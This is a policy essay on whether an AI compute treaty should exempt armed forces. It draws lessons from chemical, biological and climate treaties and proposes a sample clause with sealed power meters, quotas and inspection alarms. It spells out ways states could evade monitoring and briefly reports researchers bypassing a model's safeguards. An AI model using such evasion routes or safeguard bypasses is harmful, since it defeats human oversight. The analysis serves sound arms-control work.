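### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, regulates toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Permitted purposes include protection against chemical weapons and any military use that does not depend on poisoning people. An army may therefore use a toxic rocket fuel but may not fill shells with it. The same test applies to civilians, so a chemical on a military base has no special status.

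Armed forces need real nerve agents to test masks and antidotes, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets each party hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for protective, medical and research purposes. The party must declare any facility that makes these chemicals and open it to inspectors.

A party can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on another party's territory, including a military one. The host has no right to refuse. The Convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the AI draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory.

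| Time | Step in a challenge inspection |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before inspectors land | The host learns which site they want to see |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 36 hours | Inspectors reach the perimeter |
| Within 108 hours | The host gives access inside the perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection itself, unless both sides extend it |

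Once inspectors are inside, "managed access" rules let the inspected state protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present, or have inspectors pick a random sample of rooms instead of entering them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

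Managed access developed after the United States reconsidered its own inspection proposal. In 1984 it proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union seemed certain to reject. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American agencies had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their secret sites. Britain had meanwhile begun practice inspections at its military bases, and these suggested that a host could protect most secrets without defeating the purpose of the inspection. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed a version that gave the host more protection.

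No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request would reveal what the accuser's spies suspect and perhaps how they know it. If inspectors found nothing, the accused would look innocent and could demand an inspection in return. Governments also have gentler options. After the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent, Britain asked the Convention's inspectorate to identify the substance but did not demand entry to Russian laboratories. When the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using a choking agent in Ukraine, it did not request an inspection of Russian sites either.

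This history supports managed access, at least as a legal provision that major military powers will sign. It gives less support to challenge inspections, which states are likely to be reluctant to use. A treaty should therefore rely mainly on routine inspections, which don't require anyone to make an accusation.

The timetable would also be too slow for software, because an operator can erase a model in minutes, while nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory can find long afterwards. The host could drive two eight-chip servers off the site before it had to start recording vehicles. Inspectors who got in after four and a half days could still count the chips in a hall of 10,000, but they would learn little about how the chips had been used unless meters or logs had been recording it all along.

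Armed forces may not accept the limits on AI that they accepted on nerve gas, because they expect far more from AI than they ever got from gas. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare chemical weapons with nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible yet far from abolished. They explain the difference by arguing that states give up weapons they don't especially value.

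### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Vaccine research needs live pathogens, so the negotiators could not ban them outright. They set no quantity limits and created no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

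Negotiators accepted a weak text for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. The United States had less reason to insist on them because it had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, which eventually employed some 30,000 people. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former director of Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said that the plant could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year if war came.

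In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West got its first detailed inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in the programme's Biopreparat network, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, starting with non-military sites, but the arrangement broke down before outsiders visited the military laboratories.

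A ban on military work would not have been enough without inspection of civilian institutes, because the largest part of the Soviet programme looked civilian. An exemption for protective work also let the Soviet Union claim a protective purpose for almost anything a visitor might see. Without agreed quantities, a vaccine project differed from a weapons project mainly in intent.

The case also shows why relying on whistleblowers is risky. If each of the 30,000 employees had a 2% chance of reporting, as assumed earlier, disclosure would have been practically certain, yet most of the programme's secrets stayed hidden for about 15 years. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and leaving the country was very hard. For an AI treaty, even a one-year delay in disclosure could be too long.

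Each side suspected the other. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were also running a secret programme. Such beliefs are hard to disprove when nobody can inspect defensive laboratories, and each side can then use the other's imagined violation to justify its own. Most parties still seem to have obeyed this treaty, perhaps because they saw little use for the weapons, so the Soviet case doesn't show that every uninspected treaty fails.

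### Military emissions

Climate negotiators gave armed forces a partial exemption from emissions accounting. Before the 1997 Kyoto conference, the Pentagon worried that limits on fuel would restrict training and operations abroad. The parties agreed that national totals would exclude fuel for international flights and shipping, as well as emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Fuel that armed forces burned at home still counted. The United States had pressed hardest for the exemption but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

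The 2015 Paris Agreement contains no military exemption, but it does not require states to publish their military emissions separately. Many governments include these emissions in broader categories, report only part of them or treat the data as confidential. In 2022 the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated that armed forces cause about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They extrapolated from the few armed forces that publish usable data, so the estimate could be far off.

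The Kyoto Protocol's emissions limits were separate from its reporting rules, and secrecy about military emissions has continued after the formal exemption from the limits ended. A state exempt from a limit on chips could still be required to report how many it holds. Without that total, other parties cannot tell whether the number of exempt chips is growing.

A gap of this size matters less in a climate agreement than in a chip treaty. Warming depends on total emissions, so an agreement that covers 94.5% of them still achieves most of its purpose. But one dangerous model might be enough to defeat a chip treaty. If armed forces held 5.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would have 1.1 million, enough for about 38 simultaneous runs of the 29,000-chip size calculated at the start.

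### AI laws and the two diplomatic tracks

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The legal reason for the exclusion is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. The Act still applies if a company sells one system to both hospitals and an air force, or if someone later puts a military system to civilian use. This would keep most of today's frontier models under the rules, since their makers also sell to civilians. A model that a defence ministry trained in secret for its own use would be exempt, however large it was. The Act provides no inspectors who could enter a military site to check that a system's purpose is exclusively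 military.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy goes further and excludes national defence altogether, as the organisation's founding statute has done since 1949. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Both organisations already had limited powers over defence, so neither text is evidence that governments examined military AI and judged it safe. The states that negotiate a chip treaty, by contrast, could give it any scope they liked.

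The UN also clearly separates civilian from military AI, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). In 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to non-military uses. Military AI has its own resolutions and meetings.

Many countries support international efforts to govern military AI, but some of those that matter most do not. According to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), 63 countries endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but China, India and Israel did not. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for further talks on military AI, and the United States and Russia were among the five opposed. The United States also voted for a 2024 resolution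 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but voted against its successor a year later.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

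Neither track covers a large general-purpose model that an army trains for itself. The civilian bodies may not discuss it, and the talks on autonomous weapons concern the use of force, not the computing power behind it. The broader military talks could in principle take it up. But Bruun and colleagues report that when the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views in 2025, many wanted rules on how armed forces apply AI rather than on the technology itself. A limit on military chips would regulate the technology, so its supporters would have to persuade those governments or negotiate elsewhere.

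### Where the analogies fail

AI chips have many more uses than uranium or nerve agents. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think a ban on all its military uses is unworkable. An inspector who finds weapon-grade uranium at an undeclared site has something close to proof of a weapons program, but one who finds 1,000 undeclared chips knows only that the register was breached, not what the chips were for. Rules on chips must also be practical for ordinary offices and universities, which nuclear treaties rarely had to cover.

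AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear hardware. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. A treaty on chips could also start with two countries. Lamberth and Scharre find that simple, complete bans have usually held up best in war, but that the United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated limits when only two parties had to agree and the rules covered peacetime production.

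Software has no good counterpart in the older treaties. Stolen uranium makes a fixed number of bombs, and inspectors can in principle recover it, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model. Earlier military exemptions released a limited quantity of material, but if an exemption allowed armed forces to train AI models, anyone who obtained a model, including people outside those forces, could copy it without limit.

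Commercial firms lead in AI, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes and nearly all the chemical and biological weapons programmes. US chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required some paperwork and inspections but did not restrict their main products. A chip treaty would restrict the product that frontier AI companies most want to sell, so they would gain far more from being classed as military than chemical companies did.

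## Choosing and drafting a rule for military computing

AI companies would gain so much from military status that a chip treaty has to either define that status carefully or not use it. Drafters have roughly six options, ranging from treating armed forces like everyone else to exempting them entirely. The ratings below are judgements.

| Rule | Would armed forces accept it? | Could a rival verify it? | Room to relabel commercial work | Effect on secret breakout | Fairness to other states |
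|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limits and inspections for all | Almost certainly not | Better than any other | None | None | High |
| Same limits, gentler inspection at secret sites | Possibly | Partly now, better in a few years | Little | Small | Medium |
| Exemption for named narrow uses | Probably | Only if the list is precise | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Medium |
| Fixed quota of exempt compute | Probably, if it is large | The total, but not the use | Up to the quota | Days or hours for a useful quota | Low if only great powers have one |
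| One joint international project | Probably not | Inside the project, yes | Little | Small, unless a member seizes the project | Depends on who may join |
| Civilian AI only | Yes | Barely | Very large | Hardly any time left | Low |

The breakout column covers only secret breaches. A state willing to break the treaty openly could take over its own declared data centres. An exemption adds a place where a state can train AI models without anyone noticing.

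### Equal limits, with or without equal inspection

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes closest to the strictest rule. The paper calls for states to check one another's military AI rather than their own, with tamper-resistant equipment to monitor the computing power that goes into it. Its case for limiting that power rests on the hypothesis that computing power is more closely tied to specific risks in military systems than in AI generally. That could easily be wrong for weapons, since a small model can steer a drone. But the case for a treaty to prevent loss of control doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because a large general model is about as hard to control in a ministry's data centre as in a company's.

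Equal treatment is the fairest rule and the easiest to verify, but armed forces would almost certainly refuse it. Neither the United States nor China signed a declaration on military AI at a 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The declaration's 20 points were fairly mild, such as human oversight of weapons and clear chains of command. Governments that did not sign it are unlikely to let a rival's engineers into a signals intelligence centre.

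Scher and colleagues keep the limits but make inspection easier to accept. Under Article VII, paragraph 5 of their draft treaty, the technical body chooses chip-use verification methods for each cluster based on how likely it is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might get more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around the remaining visits.

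A commercial data centre, for example, might host resident inspectors and have samples of its work re-run. An intelligence agency's data centre might instead have sealed power meters that report only alarms, slow connections between groups of chips, and two escorted visits a year to check the seals and cabling. The agency would keep its programs and data secret, and its rival would still have some evidence that nobody was training a large model there.

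The commentary on Article VII concedes that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if states see it as unfair. They would have some reason to, because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Either could block strict treatment of its own sites, while India or Brazil could not. Published criteria that apply to every party would help, as would a ceiling on how many of a state's chips can count as sensitive.

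Paragraph 3 of the same article could matter more than paragraph 5. If the available methods can't give enough assurance about some hardware, paragraph 3 requires the owner to switch it off and inspectors or approved devices to keep confirming that it stays off. Paragraph 5 doesn't suspend this duty, so an army that refused physical access before the automated checks were good enough would have to shut down its cluster. The final text should say this explicitly, because generals will otherwise read paragraph 5 as an exemption.

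The automated checks aren't good enough yet. Harack and colleagues think that about five years of serious effort would make them good enough for data centres but not for AI-enabled weapons, so gentler inspection suits a ministry's data centre much better than its drones.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where an inspector might see secrets unrelated to AI. They think states could do this within one to two years. The US Army and Air Force are instead offering AI developers land on their bases.

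### Exempting named uses

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a civilian version of this rule. It makes exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars, and some of that work may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. A military list might add mine detection, missile defence and weather forecasting.

Such a list works if its entries describe models rather than missions. Inspectors could use a trusted cluster to check whether a model fits an entry such as "models trained only on sonar recordings, with up to 10 billion weights". An entry such as "intelligence analysis" or "cyber defence" would permit any frontier language model.

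Many narrow models may not need the exemption. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data, so a model with 10 billion weights would have to process nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is more sonar data than most navies have. The most useful entry on the list is probably the one suggested earlier, for processors installed in a vehicle or weapon, because inspectors can tell whether it applies by looking at the hardware.

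Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can separate military AI from civilian AI. In their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that the two are so intertwined, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to examine both military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to earn premiums from governments and to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets.

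Separate hardware would do the most to prevent relabelling. If exempt work could run only on specially marked chips, and those chips could do nothing else, a company could not quietly move a commercial project under the exemption. This would make the exemption easier to police but would not make it safe, because a correctly labelled military model can escape its makers' control as easily as an unlabelled one.

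### How large a quota could be

A quota would let each state keep a fixed number of H100-equivalents outside the limits and inspections. Generals might like this because they wouldn't have to explain what the chips were for, but the arithmetic makes a quota much less attractive.

At FP8 precision and 50% utilisation, as in the earlier example of an undeclared cluster, N chips finish a run of F operations in F ÷ (N × 0.99 × 10^15) seconds. This calculation uses a rate about two and a half times the 16-bit rate in most of the earlier examples, because a quota has to be safe against a competent cheat.

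| Exempt H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP (draft's cap on further training of existing models) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (draft's ban on new training) | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37 days | 1 year | 100 years |
| 400 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 3,200 | 9 hours | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

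For a training run of 10^24 FLOP to take more than a year, the quota can be no larger than 32 H100-equivalents, only twice what the draft lets anyone own without declaring it. For a run at the draft's cap on further training to take that long, the quota would have to be three chips. A treaty that banned only runs above 10^26 FLOP could allow a quota of about 3,200, but that threshold is a hundred times the draft's limit.

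Challenge inspections would not make a bigger quota safe. Under the draft, a state must open a suspect site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. Even if the Council called for one the minute a run began at a site with 10,000 exempt chips, inspectors might not get in until about four hours before the run passed 10^24 FLOP.

Like the draft's limit on undeclared clusters, the quota would have to shrink as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a quota of 3,200 chips would have to fall to about 1,070 after one year and 360 after two. Armed forces would resent handing over two-thirds of their exempt chips every year. Allies could also pool their quotas. Ten states with 3,200 chips each could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days.

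Giving every state a quota would be fairer, however. If only the United States and China had quotas, other states would compare the arrangement to the NPT. If 190 states each had a quota of 3,200 H100-equivalents, the treaty would exempt 608,000, about 3% of all those sold by the end of 2025.

A rival would also have trouble checking the number. At the end of 2025, a 1% error in the world's chip accounts would have been 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than sixty times a quota of 3,200. Inspectors could count new chips as they entered the exempt site and meter its electricity at the fence. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 3,200 H100-equivalents draw about 4 megawatts and 10,000 draw about 13, so a meter would reveal a large excess but not a small one.

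Splitting a quota of 3,200 chips into 100 groups of 32, with only slow links between them, would make it less dangerous. Each group could run the largest open models but would need a year to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself. Training methods that rarely exchange updates between groups would weaken this protection, and a single group could still pass the cap on further training in 37 days. Inspectors would also have to check the cabling, so the quota would become a gentler form of inspection.

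### One joint project

Another idea is to let only a single international body train above the limit. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a highly secure laboratory for this purpose and suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs and would check one another's enforcement. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the consortium with a global compute cap, so that its researchers could work without racing anyone.

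The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would build more capable ones only if that worked, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest placing the laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore, or using a network of fewer than ten laboratories if one site proves too limiting.

Armed forces would probably dislike a joint laboratory almost as much as equal treatment, because they would lose their own frontier projects and depend on a facility shared with rivals. The proposal does not address whether governments would accept the moratorium. Its fairness would depend on the details, because all states could share the benefits but security concerns might restrict the most sensitive research to only a few of them.

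States can verify what happens inside the joint laboratory more easily than what happens outside it. Harack and colleagues count pooled projects among the agreements that states can verify today, since a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses their resources. But this information would not tell members whether one of them was running a second project at home. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, on which about 130,000 people worked at its peak, as proof that a big project can keep secrets. It is equally good evidence that a state could hide a rival project. It also shows that security can fail, since Soviet spies got inside.

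A deeper problem with exempting a multinational laboratory is that the danger does not depend on who builds the system. States will want to exceed the limit for their own projects if doing so is safe, and a multinational laboratory shouldn't exceed it either if the result might be disastrous. Scholefield and colleagues reject such an exemption, and Miotti's own draft treaty doesn't contain one.

A joint laboratory without competitors could spend years on each step, which would reduce some of the danger by avoiding haste. But more time helps only if the staff can tell when a model is safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs. They also warn that the spread of methods for getting the same ability from smaller models could make the largest models much more powerful. A joint project with its own ceiling, slightly above everyone else's,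 would be easier to defend than one with none.

### A treaty for civilian AI only

Leaving out armed forces altogether would be the easiest option to negotiate. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states whose regulation of civilian AI met common standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and might refuse to sell those states chips.

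Trager, Kreps and Harack expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most frontier development takes place, and expected military arms control to be slow. They also hoped that civilian rules would test methods that might later apply to armed forces. They don't argue that military AI is safe, and *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* adds that military and intelligence systems will probably need a distinct regulatory approach.

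The boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to draw. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. Elsewhere in the same report, they separate civilian from military AI by the context in which people use it. These definitions conflict if a company builds a model for general sale and then installs it on a classified network. The model would be civilian under the first definition, because it was not built under state authority, but military under the second, because of its use.

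The better test is whether a model was built under military direction, because a commercial model then wouldn't become exempt just by gaining a defence customer. A company could still train its next model under a ministry's direction and sell it to the public a year later. That gap might be tolerable in a treaty that sets safety standards, but it would be serious in one that limits training, because military direction would be the only legal way to build a better model.

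An article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, draws a parallel with the Cold War. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades.

### A sample clause

For a treaty meant to slow dangerous AI, the best rule is probably to hold military chips to the same limits as civilian ones, inspect them less intrusively, and cap the number that qualify for this lighter inspection. A clause might read as follows, with negotiable numbers in brackets.

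> 1. The training limits apply to every AI chip, whoever owns it and whatever work it does, including work under a military contract.
> 2. A party may register a data hall as sensitive if every AI chip in it does classified work for that party. The hall must have its own entrance, power meter and network connection.
> 3. Inspectors enter a sensitive hall only on agreed visits. Between visits, sealed devices measure the hall's power use and network traffic and report only alarms. Both sides must have examined the devices.
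> 4. A party's sensitive halls may hold [3,200] H100-equivalents in total, in groups of at most [32] with only slow links between groups.
> 5. If an alarm stays unexplained or a device stays broken for [48] hours, the party must switch off the chips until inspectors are satisfied.
> 6. Nobody may sell or commercially use a model trained or modified in a sensitive hall.

The 48-hour period is based on the draft's limit on operations. If a party linked all 3,200 chips as soon as a device failed, they would perform about 5.5 × 10^23 operations in 48 hours, just over half the limit. An annex would deal with processors installed in vehicles and weapons.

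Suppose a cloud provider has 50,000 H100-equivalents at one site. A defence ministry uses 2,000 of them for classified work, and the rest serve the public. Those 2,000 can go into a sensitive hall if the provider gives it a separate entrance, meter and network connection. The other 48,000 stay under ordinary inspection. If the provider uses them to train a new model to sell to both the ministry and the public, the usual limit applies.

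The ministry also runs its payroll assistant on the public part of the site, so inspectors might see some of that work when they re-run samples. If this worries the ministry, it can move the assistant into the sensitive hall, where it will count against the ceiling. Having to choose would help officials identify which of their work is really secret.

The separation costs money because the provider can't rent idle classified chips to anyone else. If the 2,000 chips sit idle half the time, it loses about 8.8 million chip-hours a year, worth some $18 million at $2 an hour. The provider would pass this cost on to the ministry and might lobby for permission to run commercial work on the idle chips. Negotiators should refuse, because relabelling would be easiest in a hall with mixed customers. Mixed work also spoils the measurements. Scher and Thiergart point out that power readings for a whole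 data centre are useless if power-hungry non-AI work shares the building.

The clause fails in at least two cases. One is a war, when the ministry may suddenly need 5,000 more chips, which would break the ceiling. It could borrow them from the public part of the site if the treaty let it withhold records of its work for, say, 30 days. The alarms would have to keep working throughout, because 5,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in just over two days.

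The clause is also written for halls in the ministry's own country. If an American provider hosts classified Australian work in Sydney, the chips should clearly count towards Australia's ceiling. If it hosts that work in Virginia, the current text allows a sensitive hall only if the work counts as American. An extra sentence could count the chips towards the ceiling of the state whose secrets they handle and require the host's consent. Otherwise the United States could use its allies' ceilings to enlarge its own.

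A rival might also try to abuse paragraph 5 by sabotaging the sealed devices during a crisis to force an army to switch off its chips. Spare devices on site would reduce this risk, and 48 hours should be long enough to install them.

### Signs of abuse

Even a tightly drafted clause needs people to look for violations. Some of the evidence below comes from the inspection methods that Baker and colleagues describe, and some from ordinary business records.

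| Sign | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A hall has room for more chips than the state declared | Building plans before construction, then a visit to compare them with the building |
| Chips go in as replacements, but the old ones never come out | Delivery records, camera footage and certificates of destruction |
| A hall trains a model instead of running one | Alarms from sealed power meters and network devices |
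| Monitoring devices break unusually often | A shared log of faults, compared with other sites |
| A company moves ordinary customers into a sensitive hall | Invoices, network records and interviews with staff |
| A commercial model improves with no declared training run to explain it | Public tests of the model, compared with the company's training records |
| Civilian data centres become military property after the treaty starts | Land records, leases and procurement notices |
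| Leading researchers leave companies for secret work | Employment records and a sudden stop in publications |
| An army shows abilities that permitted models can't explain | Intelligence reports and observation of exercises or combat |

Most of these have innocent explanations. Meters break, armies buy buildings, and a company can improve a product with better software around the same model. Inspectors would need several years of records from before the treaty to know what was normal.

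Building plans deserve particular attention because they give warning before any training starts. The IAEA already checks the design of nuclear plants, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms in a similar way. This would be easiest at sites not yet built.

Staff movements could also give an early warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that frontier development probably depends on a few hundred of them. If fifty of those people took government jobs in one year and stopped publishing, a foreign intelligence agency would probably notice. This sign will weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

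Commercial relabelling should be easier to catch than a secret military project, because a company has to sell the model to profit from it. Competitors would then study the model closely and have strong reason to complain. A model that never leaves a ministry's own network might be detected only through a sudden change in what the armed forces can do, after the prohibited training has finished.

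## Judging the risk if only military AI progress continues

A treaty with the broadest military exemption would stop civilian AI progress but let armed forces continue theirs. The world might still be safer than with no treaty, because military progress alone would probably be slower. But it might instead be more dangerous, because armed forces work in secret and want AI partly for fighting. Which effect is larger depends first on how much of today's AI industry would continue under military control.

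### Four versions of a military-only world

Armed forces might keep only the computing power they have today. The total isn't public, but the El Capitan supercomputer has the equivalent of 45,000 H100s, about 0.3% of the 14 million that the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025. Progress would slow a great deal but not stop, because better algorithms would get more out of the same machines each year.

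Governments could instead take over commercial chips and staff. If the US government requisitioned 5% of those five companies' chips, it would have about 700,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 24 simultaneous runs of the size calculated at the start. A government that feared a rival's project would be tempted to do this, because the treaty would have left many of the chips underused.

AI companies might also carry on under defence contracts with the same chips and staff, which would slow progress least. The US government has already defended commercial computing on military grounds. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government supported Elon Musk's data centre in a federal lawsuit by saying it had used his company's AI, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran.

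Finally, one state's military might keep advancing its AI while its rival's stopped. This could happen if one side secretly broke a treaty that the other obeyed, or if the great powers kept exemptions that smaller states had given up.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between delay and mishandling. Suppose that if all sectors keep making progress, there is a 90% chance that somebody builds a dangerous system within some period, and a 20% chance that its owners then mishandle it and cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If military-only progress cuts the chance of building the system to 50%, the risk is lower only if the chance of mishandling stays below 0.18 ÷ 0.5, or 36%. With these numbers, armed forces could handle AI considerably worse than companies do, and the world would still be safer during that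 period.

The next table repeats the calculation for each version. All its numbers are invented too.

| What continues | Chance of a dangerous system in the period | Mishandling must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under defence contracts | 80% | 22.5% |
| Armed forces with commercial chips and staff | 70% | 26% |
| One state's military only | 40% | 45% |
| Armed forces with their present computing | 15% | No limit |

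If the chance of a dangerous system is 15%, the risk would stay below 18% even if such a system were certain to be mishandled. Under defence contracts, a small increase in the chance of mishandling would cancel the benefit.

The break-even point also depends on the length of the period. Over two such periods, with the same chances in each, the probability that somebody builds the system is 99% if all sectors continue and 75% if only armed forces do. The break-even point then falls from 36% to about 26%, and over a very long time it approaches 20%. So a delay has lasting value only if people use it, for example to make AI safer or to negotiate a treaty that also covers armed forces.

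### How much slower military progress would be

The best argument that risk would fall is that armed forces spend far less on AI than companies do. Mishra and colleagues give estimates of global military spending on AI of $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast of $38.8 billion by 2028. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly on data centres. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the three months to October 2025 were about $51 billion, more than the forecast for global military spending on AI in all of 2028.

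The comparison is rough because the companies' figure includes some buildings and servers that have little to do with AI, and the military figure probably omits secret programmes. Military budgets can also grow quickly when governments are afraid. The United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. If it put a tenth of that into AI and spent half of that tenth on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year. That is more than the low estimate of China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

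Even on a small budget, armed forces could easily afford the 10^26 FLOP run described at the start, whose chips cost nearly $900 million, about 2% of the 2028 forecast. They would find it much harder to pay for the thousands of experiments and repeated tenfold increases in scale that commercial investors have financed.

It is less clear whether chips would keep improving without commercial demand. Military customers have supported a chip industry before. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in America, mainly for missiles and spacecraft, and in 1968 it still bought more than a third. But chip factories were much cheaper then. TSMC alone invested about $40 billion in 2025, slightly more than the forecast for all military AI spending in 2028.

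Sales of phones and laptops would still fund some advances in chip manufacturing, because a treaty on AI chips wouldn't limit them. Progress in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would probably slow more, because they depend more on demand from AI. The effect also depends on which civilian uses of AI the treaty allows. If companies could keep selling access to existing models, they would keep buying better chips to run them, and armed forces could buy the same chips. A ban on civilian training alone might therefore do little to slow chip progress.

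Military projects would also have fewer researchers. Many of the leading companies' staff are foreign nationals who would struggle to get security clearance, and others would refuse the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested the company's part in Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. However, some of the excluded researchers might join a rival's project, and a government that took over whole companies would keep many of the most important researchers.

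Fewer organisations would be racing, which usually reduces the pressure to cut corners. Armed forces rarely publish their best models, so criminals and terrorists would have weaker models to work with. Both advantages hold in all four versions, but they are smaller if contractors may sell their military models to the public.

### Scrutiny and access in June 2026

Secrecy could make mishandling more likely, because fewer outsiders could find mistakes. The brief withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how outsiders can help. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was a stronger cybersecurity model for selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports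 that the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. The company said the technique revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Even if that is right, an outside company found a weakness that the earlier testers had apparently missed. A classified project could hire testers, but it wouldn't have thousands of independent customers and competitors looking for faults. It would also face fewer people trying to exploit them.

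The episode is also a small test of whether government users keep a powerful model when civilians lose it. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Parts of the NSA reportedly lost Mythos 5, although staff there may have kept earlier versions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic may have contributed to that loss. CISA, America's civilian cyberdefence agency, reportedly had an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in mid-June, but the White House had not yet given the agency clear rules for using it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

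On 26 June the Commerce Department then let selected companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed offline until 30 June, so for four days trusted institutions had a recent model while the public had neither.

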